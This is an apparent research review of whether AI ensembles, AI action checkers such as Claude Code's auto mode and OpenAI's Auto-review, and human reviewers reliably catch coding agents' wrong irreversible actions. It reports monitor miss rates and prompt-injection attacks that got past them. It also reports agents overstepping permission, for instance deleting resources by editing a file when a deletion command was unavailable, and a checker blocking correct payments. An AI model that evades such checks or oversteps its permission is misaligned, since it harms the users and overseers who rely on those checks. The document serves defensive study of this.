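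Better models also make fewer easy mistakes, so their remaining errors tend to fall on the hardest questions and overlap more, even if the models are no more alike in other ways. CAPA corrects for average accuracy but not for differences in question difficulty. Its chance term assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly across questions. They won't if some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software.

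Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, those questions could make up half the recorded errors of a model that misses 4%, but only a small part of the errors of a model that misses 40%. Every other good model would also give the same "wrong" answers. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, are flawed. After researchers revised the set, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last place to second.

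Some of the reported convergence may therefore come from the tests, but some is probably genuine, because many of the models still made plenty of real mistakes. For example, the Llama model that received the unfair marks got only 51% of the questions right.

### Forecasts, estimates and calculations

Many decisions don't come with a list of options. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times since.

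The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the effective-number formula. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

But Spiro's definition of error makes a high correlation likely. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Any forecast between 0% and 100% is therefore too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so forecasters all err in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the events and independently pick numbers scattered around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86.

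The 0.77 shows that averaging the three models would help very little, but not that they have the same blind spots. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Numerical estimates avoid this problem because errors can be any size. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 openly available models, most of them small, on 529 estimation questions. It measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

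Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate that figure, and methods that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After removing that tendency, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69, so the models shared more specific mistakes too. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answers in the answer key changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so errors in the key weren't the main cause.

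The figures were somewhat lower for everyday calculations. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, gave 500 problems in areas such as finance, health and physics to five models that were current in October 2025. The models got between 45% and 63% right. Correlations between their records of right and wrong answers ranged from about 0.40 to 0.65.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference after rounding. In one problem, someone deposits $50,000 at 5% interest, compounded weekly, and wants the balance after 18 months. Three of the five models got it wrong, one of them by less than $2. Their answers all differed, so a system that required those models to agree would have detected a problem.

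### Can a panel beat its best member?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on a task that resembles a checker's work. Each model read a short text and decided whether it supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

The nine judges were each wrong on about a third of 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer.

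Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from two developers, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

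Many of the items were ambiguous, and the majority opinion among people isn't always correct. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent judges. Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth about 4 to 6 independent judges, but that comparison is shaky because people wrote the answer key and the simulated human panels drew their answers independently for each item.

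In Kohli's main test, the majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single model scored 71.8%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 scored by the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

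Part of the reason is that the weakest model scored only 0.577, and its vote counted as much as the best model's. The numerical estimates showed a similar pattern. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced their error by 6.6%, but none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, or all but about five. The vote was wrong on about 48, so on roughly 43 of them an outvoted model had the right answer. The difficulty is identifying which model is right. Maryanskyy (2026) argues in *When Agents Disagree* that variety in a team improves the final answer if the method of selecting it is good enough, and makes it worse otherwise.

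Before deleting a database, an agent can treat any disagreement among models as a reason to look for new evidence instead of choosing an answer immediately. On the Colombian test, this would have flagged nearly all of the majority vote's mistakes that some model could have corrected, but also many questions that the majority got right.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

It is tempting to conclude that forecasting models are the most alike and Kohli's judges the least, but the studies measure different things:

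| Study | What it compares | Result | With unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong option when both models err | 60% and 42% | 33% and 13%, if every wrong option is equally tempting |
| Kohli | Right or wrong | 0.39 | 0 |
| Herambourg and colleagues | Right or wrong | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Size and direction of numerical error | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0 |
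| Spiro | Forecast minus outcome | 0.77 | Possibly well above 0 |

Two models can always fail together without ever giving the same wrong answer. For a system that requires agreement before it acts, this is less dangerous than having models that rarely fail together but give identical answers when they do. If the checker only answers yes or no, there is only one possible wrong answer, so models that fail together always give the same one.

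The same positive correlation between two checkers' failures gives a higher coincident-failure ratio when failures are rarer. If each checker fails at a rate p, and the correlation between their failures is r, the ratio is 1 + r(1 − p)/p. Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, so a correlation of 0.39 means they failed together about 1.8 times as often as independent judges would. For two checkers that were wrong 1% of the time, the same correlation would give a ratio of about 40. The correlation might not stay the same as mistakes became rarer, but a small ratio on a hard test is little evidence that reliable checkers would also have a small ratio.

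Differences in difficulty between questions can raise any of these correlations. Kohli tried to account for this by sorting items by how much people disagreed about them. This measure of difficulty explained only a small part of the shared error, but the items people find hard may not be the ones models find hard. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) instead adjusted for the models' own average score on each question. In one group of models, this lowered the correlation between their deviations across 62 tasks only from 0.90 to 0.84.

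Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in an answer key look exactly like an error that every judge makes, and that they don't change how much the judges disagree. They suggest marking the answers against two keys whose errors are unrelated. The part of the apparent error that shows up under both keys is then more likely to come from the judges.

### When every model is wrong

As the shop's three checkers illustrated, pairwise figures don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for any group of three or more models. As Chen acknowledges, the mathematics is old, and four questions are enough to show it. Suppose models A, B and C make these mistakes:

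| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the correlation between every pair is zero. But all three models are wrong together on one question in case 1 and on none in case 2. A majority vote does worse in case 2, because a different pair of models is wrong on each of three questions.

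Figures for how often two AI models fail together become more misleading as a panel grows. Chen shows that a standard statistical model fitted to these figures predicts that failures shared by the whole panel will eventually disappear as it grows, even when there are some cases that every AI model gets wrong.

In June 2026, Chen reported that 67 models from 21 providers had all failed the same 17 of 330 maths questions, more than twice as many as expected from the pairwise figures. A later audit found that all 17 were evaluation errors. In 16 cases the marking was at fault, for example because no response could match the reference answer, and in the other, an answer had been cut off. The corrected page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), reports no maths question that every model failed, and none among 54 hard science questions without answer options.

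The proof doesn't depend on these results, but the correction suggests that in practice, on questions with clear answers, a large and varied pool nearly always includes a model that is right. However, a company is unlikely to consult 67 models before deleting a database, and a smaller panel is less likely to include one that is right. Zero failures in 330 questions is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%.

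The true rate of shared mistakes may also differ between wrong approvals and wrong blocks. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, letting the dependence between votes vary with the right answer. The fitted model predicted losses on new items and helped choose how many votes to require when one kind of mistake was more serious than the other.

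### Does asking the same model many times help?

Some engineers are much more optimistic about voting. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose splitting a job into small steps with checkable answers and running each step five times. The system takes the most common answer, and if the vote is close, it adds more runs, up to thirteen.

If each run is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of five runs is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and a majority vote of thirteen about once in a million. The second rate would meet the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, which allows 3.4 defects per million. Patel and colleagues report reaching exactly 3.4 per million on financial documents, customer support and contracts.

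Voting does reduce random errors. Patel and colleagues cite earlier research in which it raised a model's score on school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. *Odds Law* (2026) also proves that shared causes of error don't always limit how accurate a vote can be. If every voter is still more likely to be right than wrong on every question, the majority will be right when the group is large enough, though correlated errors mean that more voters are needed. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, the vote fails on questions that most voters get wrong.

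The Six Sigma calculation assumes that runs with different random seeds err independently. But the same paper reports correlations of 0.42 before any variation in randomness, 0.18 with such variation and 0.08 between different model families. It also gives a formula for correlated errors:

error rate = (1 − r) × error rate if independent + r × p

Here r is the correlation and p is the error rate of one run. With r = 0.08 and p = 5%, thirteen votes are wrong about 0.4% of the time, or 4,000 times per million, which is more than a thousand times the target. With r = 0.39, the correlation among Kohli's judges, thirteen votes would be wrong about 2% of the time, so using them instead of one would reduce errors by less than a factor of three.

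Patel and colleagues write that the system could tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.99. Rearranging their formula gives a limit of about 0.00005 for thirteen votes, so the 0.99 figure seems to be an algebra mistake. The formula also relies on pairwise correlation, so it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. Confirming an error rate of 3.4 per million directly would take nearly 900,000 checked steps with no mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that every model shares.

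Fortuna and Bertalanič's results help explain why the assumption sounds reasonable. On any one question, repeated runs of a model varied independently around that model's average answer. But the average was often far from the truth, and every run shared that error. Across all questions, the errors of two runs had a correlation of 0.91. Teams of thirty runs reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas runs with no shared error would have reduced it by at least 74%.

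Letting the runs discuss their answers could make the result look more trustworthy than it was. After three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but their shared error had barely changed.

Other studies found similarly small gains from repetition:

- In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models stood in for individual voters. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of them, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the worst-served group.
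- *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents. Asking the same question three times and taking a vote changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction. Varying the question brought gains of 0.2 to 1.1 points, but a larger sample didn't confirm a benefit.
- *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each run a different strategy for solving competition maths problems, such as working backwards. This didn't overcome the shared mistakes, and the choice of model mattered more.

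### What about agents' actions?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from test questions. The study closest to an agent's decisions is *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), in which models planned tasks by choosing tools and ordering the steps. The system generated many plans and picked the most common one. When that plan was wrong for Qwen3.5-9B, a fresh set of attempts led to the same wrong plan in 24 of 25 cases. A different way of generating plans repeated the mistake in 14 of 15 cases.

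The result was less stable for GPT-4o-mini, which repeated the same wrong choice in only 5 of 22 cases when its method of generating plans changed. Changing the method can therefore sometimes keep a model from repeating a mistake. Many of the wrong plans would have passed a check of their form alone, because they were properly formed but used the wrong tool or connected two steps incorrectly.

Several studies from the second half of 2026 describe how newer agents fail, but they don't report how often two agents fail on the same task. In *BabelArena* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra's most common failure was leaving out a necessary tool call, while Gemini-3.1-Pro had more trouble with reasoning, often because it ignored part of the context. This difference is mildly encouraging for mixed panels, but two agents can fail on the same task for different reasons. Sharing a type of mistake also doesn't mean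 failing on the same cases, as the cosine mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment showed.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that missing tool calls made up more than half of the failures of the strongest models it tested, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. Weaker models more often called the wrong tool or repeated a call. If a strong agent tends to skip a necessary look-up, such as checking for recent orders, another strong model might not notice the omission.

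*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which examined unwanted side effects in 337 agent runs, reports the most worrying pattern for irreversible actions. Many models treated permission for one limited change as permission to update linked records or notify other people. They also confused a single calendar event with the whole series. If two models both interpret permission this broadly, both could approve deleting a database's backups when the developer had asked to delete only the database.

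Adding agents may also become less useful as each one improves. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* found that once a single agent's score passed a certain threshold, extra agents were unlikely to raise it. In 94% of the test configurations on two sets of software and command-line tasks, this threshold correctly predicted whether coordination would help. The study measured how well agents completed their tasks, so it doesn't rule out that a second agent could catch a rare, serious mistake.

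No published figure seems to exist for how often current models would jointly approve the same wrong irreversible action. The test-question studies give good reason to expect a higher rate than if the models' errors were independent, but they can't show whether two particular checkers would both approve 1% of the shop's wrong deletions or 5%. To find out, the shop would have to test both on realistic deletions it knew to be wrong, including some based on stale records.

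## Can a second AI model check an agent's actions?

Several companies already let one model approve another's actions, despite this gap in the evidence. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for most individual and team subscribers from August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions.

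### Three checkers now in use

Auto mode lets the agent search and read files without review. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because users can normally undo those edits from saved versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the checker. The checker first runs a fast filter that outputs yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the checker reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

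In this two-stage design, the second stage reviews only the actions that the first-stage filter flags. An action goes ahead if either stage approves it, so the design doesn't require two approvals. The second stage can reduce the number of actions blocked by mistake, but it can't catch anything the filter missed.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, decisions go back to the user.

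Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can shop or fill in forms. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the web page that prompted it. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, confirms that Chrome still used the critic in August 2026, but neither account gives an error rate.

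OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. A second agent, Auto-review, reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer refused seven, and in four of those cases Codex found a safer alternative.

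Auto-review receives more information than the other two checkers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review*, it reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and its tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also gather missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the shop, such a reviewer could in principle look up the latest order in orders_2 before allowing the deletion.

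### What does a checker gain by knowing less?

Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary and the tools' results from auto mode's checker. When Anthropic tested adding them, the checker became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the checker was given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it let the fewest such actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

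Checking an action in a separate conversation helps, even if the same model took the action. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions either in the conversation where they had just occurred or in a fresh one. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own earlier work. In one test, this made approval of insecure code five times as likely. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference.

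The bias was much weaker when models rated other models' work, so developers who test a checker on ready-made examples may not notice it.

Withholding information from the checker prevents it from tracing where a detail such as the name orders_2 came from. Auto-review could see the settings file, but hostile text in a file could reach it too. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands the user had not authorised. No published test seems to compare the two designs using the same models, so it is unclear which has the more serious drawback.

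Anthropic has since moved towards a compromise. It now gives the checker the current state of the project's files before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. Before the agent uploads code, Anthropic also gives the checker information on whether the destination is public or private. The checker therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of these facts. A similar rule for databases could provide the time of the latest order.

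### What do the companies' own tests show?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode's checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones from Anthropic employees' work. The checker also wrongly approved 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Because the 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, the true rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

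The fast filter alone wrongly approved 6.6% of the overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks about twentyfold but more than doubled wrong approvals. That may be a sensible tradeoff for everyday coding, where the damage from a wrong approval can often be repaired.

It is a worse trade-off for the shop. If the March rates applied to orders_2, a correct deletion would be about six times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. An approval would therefore raise the odds that the agent is right from 99 to 1 to about 580 to 1, far below the 10,000 to 1 it needs. If the filter alone had to approve, its approval would raise the odds to about 1,400 to 1, but it would also block one correct deletion in twelve.

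In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. The checker found apparent permission but did not establish whether it covered the damage the action could do. Anthropic tried changing the checker's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

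A second model can't easily solve this problem, because it has only the same ambiguous words as the agent, and only the developer knows what they were meant to cover. It could read "Delete old test databases" as consent to delete orders_2, particularly if the agent has just described orders_2 as a test database.

In August, Anthropic published more figures, from a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of these attacks, but the improvement was probably more than memorisation. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

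Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. This difference is weaker evidence, because a model graded the harm and users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

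Another August result gives little evidence that auto mode prevents attacks. Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with hostile instructions in the material they read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without any checker, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The 720 attempts were also ten repeats each of 72 scenarios. If repeats usually end the same way, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on similar attacks.

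The same test provides better evidence for a rival's checker, OpenAI's Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. The developer Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of the zero result. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher published an attack on auto mode later that month that was not in the commissioned set. It worked in three or four of five tries, depending on the version.

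Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of hostile-instruction cases that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Adding other categories, including destructive deletions, lowered the second figure to 90.2%, although OpenAI considers many of the extra misses too minor to block. The company warns that the reviewer can't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

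Anthropic and OpenAI produced or commissioned all of these error rates. Both companies deserve credit for publishing unflattering results, but each also chose the tests and decided what counted as a mistake.

### What did outsiders find?

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test of auto mode, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear scope, which led to 253 actions that changed something. Of the actions the checker reviewed, it approved 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

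Auto mode approved about 68% of right actions and 70% of wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an action was right. The tests were deliberately hard, and Ji and colleagues don't think they contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from a different mix of work. But the developer's request about old test databases is ambiguous in the same way as the requests in the tests, so auto mode's average performance on everyday actions is a poor guide to how it would treat orders_2.

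More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the checker because they were edits to project files. Counting those edits, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. The gap was widest in clean-up tasks. When the usual deletion command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file that recorded which resources existed. A rule that covers only certain tools can therefore miss an irreversible action taken with another tool.

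### Would another company's model be a better checker?

The vendors' checkers are partly independent of the agents in what they read, but less independent in how they judge. In March, auto mode's checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a Claude model was usually reviewing another Claude model. OpenAI and Google also use their own models for both the agent and the checker.

Reviews of finished code follow a similar pattern. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that 8.8% of the code changes it identified as written by agents had received some AI review, but only 1.6% had been reviewed by a different AI product from the one that wrote them. Copilot did 95.7% of the AI reviews of its own changes, whereas Claude Code did 0.5% of the AI reviews of its own. A different product may still run on the same company's model as the product that wrote the code.

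*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of same-family and cross-family checking. It tests 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems, including maths, Sudoku and general knowledge. Its main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and 80% of the answers its checker accepts are correct, the gain is 10 percentage points.

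Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled ones they would have written. Some of the difference may arise because strong models checking other families were often checking weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

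Checking helped most with problems such as Sudoku, where confirming an answer is much easier than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, because checking an answer required the same knowledge as producing it. Whether orders_2 is live is a factual question that no model can answer from its training.

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested checkers that differed in both model and evidence. The checkers had to approve or block payments to suppliers. Each one read either the emailed invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's web portal. The main experiment used twelve checkers, pairing each of four small models from different developers with each of the three sources.

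A forged source could fool the models that read it, regardless of which company made them, but it did not reliably fool models that read the other two sources. The pattern was even clearer in a smaller test of leading models, where Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave identical verdicts in all 1,020 cases. Each was wrong only when someone had altered the source it was reading. On this task, having all three models check the same invoice would have been no safer than having one check it.

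Zanolini therefore recommends counting sources instead of votes. A rule that required approvals based on at least two sources wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule. Both let through about 0.1% of frauds. In the shop, the same settings file would probably mislead all three companies' models. Three copies of one model would have a better chance of catching the error if one read the file, another read the server's activity and the third read the engineers' record of last month's move.

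The choice of model still affected how often the checker blocked correct payments. Planted notes made DeepSeek-V3.2 reject 45% of the correct payments they targeted, but they never worked on Opus or Astra. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice seemed to show signs of tampering, while the other leading models tested did not do this. One note led ten of the twelve small checkers to block correct payments, and the two that still approved were both reading the invoice. Adding an ordinary program that compared the payment with the company's record solved this, because persuasive text has no effect on such a program.

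The payments were invented, and Zanolini's preregistered plan did not include the tests of leading models. Payment details are also unusually easy to check against records, whereas there is no comparable record for checking a decision about what a user meant.

### Showing the checker what the action does

A checker can sometimes get new evidence by trying the action on a copy first. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led to running a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote an important file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, but its tool did only what the user wanted.

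The first test of auto mode used an agent from the Chinese company Z.ai and a checker from OpenAI. The checker blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of the paired harmless tasks. Using models from different companies did not help because the checker did not see the code that caused the harm. These figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it, but a checker with a different model would not have seen that code either.

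Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment with the network disconnected. It records what the command changed and gives a short report to the checker. If the checker approves, the changes stay, and if not, the system restores the earlier state. The same OpenAI model gave very different results depending on what it received:

| What the checker received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
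|---|---|---|
| No checker | 71.6% | None |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A suspicious checker could prevent most of the harm by guessing, but it also blocked most of the harmless commands. Seeing a command's effects nearly eliminated those wrong blocks. In one task, a routine database update also deleted three tables. The report of these effects showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the checker blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part the user had wanted.

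Who judges the evidence may also matter. When Wu and colleagues showed the agent its own changes after each command and let it undo them, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With Caper's checker in the same coding tool, the figure was 6.9%. That checker was a different model and decided before the changes became permanent, so the lower rate could be due to the second model, the earlier decision, or both.

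These tests focused on hidden harm, so they favour a system that can reveal it. On 682 more varied tasks, replacing auto mode's checker with Caper's reduced the rate of harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about the trial run and wrote a tool that would behave well until the run ended.

A trial run also works only for effects that the system can contain and reverse. The shop's database is on another server, so a trial with the network disconnected would show only that the agent had tried to reach it. An agent can't rehearse a payment or an email to a customer by sending it. For actions like these, the companies still rely on people. Chrome's agent stops for the user's approval before it completes a financial transaction, and Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

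## Is a human reviewer an independent check?

Leaving payments and live systems to a person makes sense if that person catches mistakes the software would miss. Anthropic published a test of this in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers swapped the text of one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to auto mode's checker.

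The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the checker blocked 937 (89%). The checker alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Checker blocked | Checker approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' and the checker's errors had been independent, both would have approved about 100 of the commands (910 × 116/1,053). They actually approved 110, a coincident-failure ratio of about 1.1, so by this measure they failed almost independently. But the ratio is not very informative here, because the testers missed 86% of the commands and it therefore could not have exceeded 1.16. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the checker caught but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands were probably harder for both.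 The correlation between their failures was still small, at about 0.09.

The testers added very little despite this near-independence. Requiring both to approve would have cut wrong approvals from 11.0% to 10.4%. Even with perfect independence, they would have fallen only to 9.5%. An independent reviewer who caught half of the dangerous commands would have cut them to 5.5%. A second checker needs a fair chance of catching the error, as well as different blind spots from the first.

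The shop would have the same problem. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If an engineer approved correct deletions at that rate and, like the testers, approved 86% of wrong ones, their approval would raise the odds that a deletion is correct from 99:1 to only about 111:1.

Anthropic sells the checker that performed best in this comparison. The testers worked in a test environment, so none of their own code was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were plainly dangerous. Willison was cautious about Anthropic's other results but readily believed that constant approval requests don't keep people safe.

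The testers were also unfamiliar with the project, whereas a real reviewer may know it well. An engineer who remembers moving live orders to orders_2 has a reason, not visible in the command, to refuse the deletion. The 13.6% is therefore good evidence about people clicking through prompts, but not about how much a well-informed person could catch.

### Approval fatigue

People tend to pay less attention to approval requests when they see too many, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's performance stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

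The 97% approval rate in normal use doesn't prove fatigue either, since most commands are harmless. But many users also turn off prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run the script setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

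Developers who are careful with code aren't necessarily careful with actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but the result gives little reason to expect warnings alone to help.

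### Prompts or plans?

Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Attention doesn't explain the whole gap, because a user can reject a safe plan just to try a different approach. Still, users do push back when asked about what they want. They also see the plan before the work begins, when changing course is easy.

This suggests asking people about the purpose and scope of a job and leaving routine commands to software. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems, including the coding agent Devin, in which users approve a plan instead of each step. But a developer who approves "find the old test databases and delete them" hasn't made a judgement about orders_2, which the agent finds only later. The agent would need to show the developer the names of the databases it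 found before deleting anything.

These extra requests could be rare, because few of an agent's actions are irreversible. In a simulation of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the important ones. In one scenario, an agent avoided approval every time by splitting a payment into small ones, unless the system also limited the total.

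*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should make clear whether the user can recover from an action. The deletion of orders_2 would then at least look different from the harmless commands before it.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

An attentive reviewer can still go wrong by trusting the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring, a related effect, shifts people's judgements towards an answer they have already seen.

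Suppose an engineer working alone from the shop's records would approve 95% of right deletions and 20% of wrong ones. Their approval would raise the odds that the deletion is right from 99 to 1 to about 470 to 1. Now suppose the engineer first reads the agent's claim that orders_2 is a test copy, and half the time accepts it without checking further. They would approve 97.5% of right deletions and 60% of wrong ones, so their approval would raise the odds to only about 160 to 1. The engineer is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second they simply repeat the agent's claim half the time.

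Much of the evidence for these effects comes from medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestions. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% to 46% of the time when it was wrong, depending on their experience. In another trial, wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had been trained to use AI.

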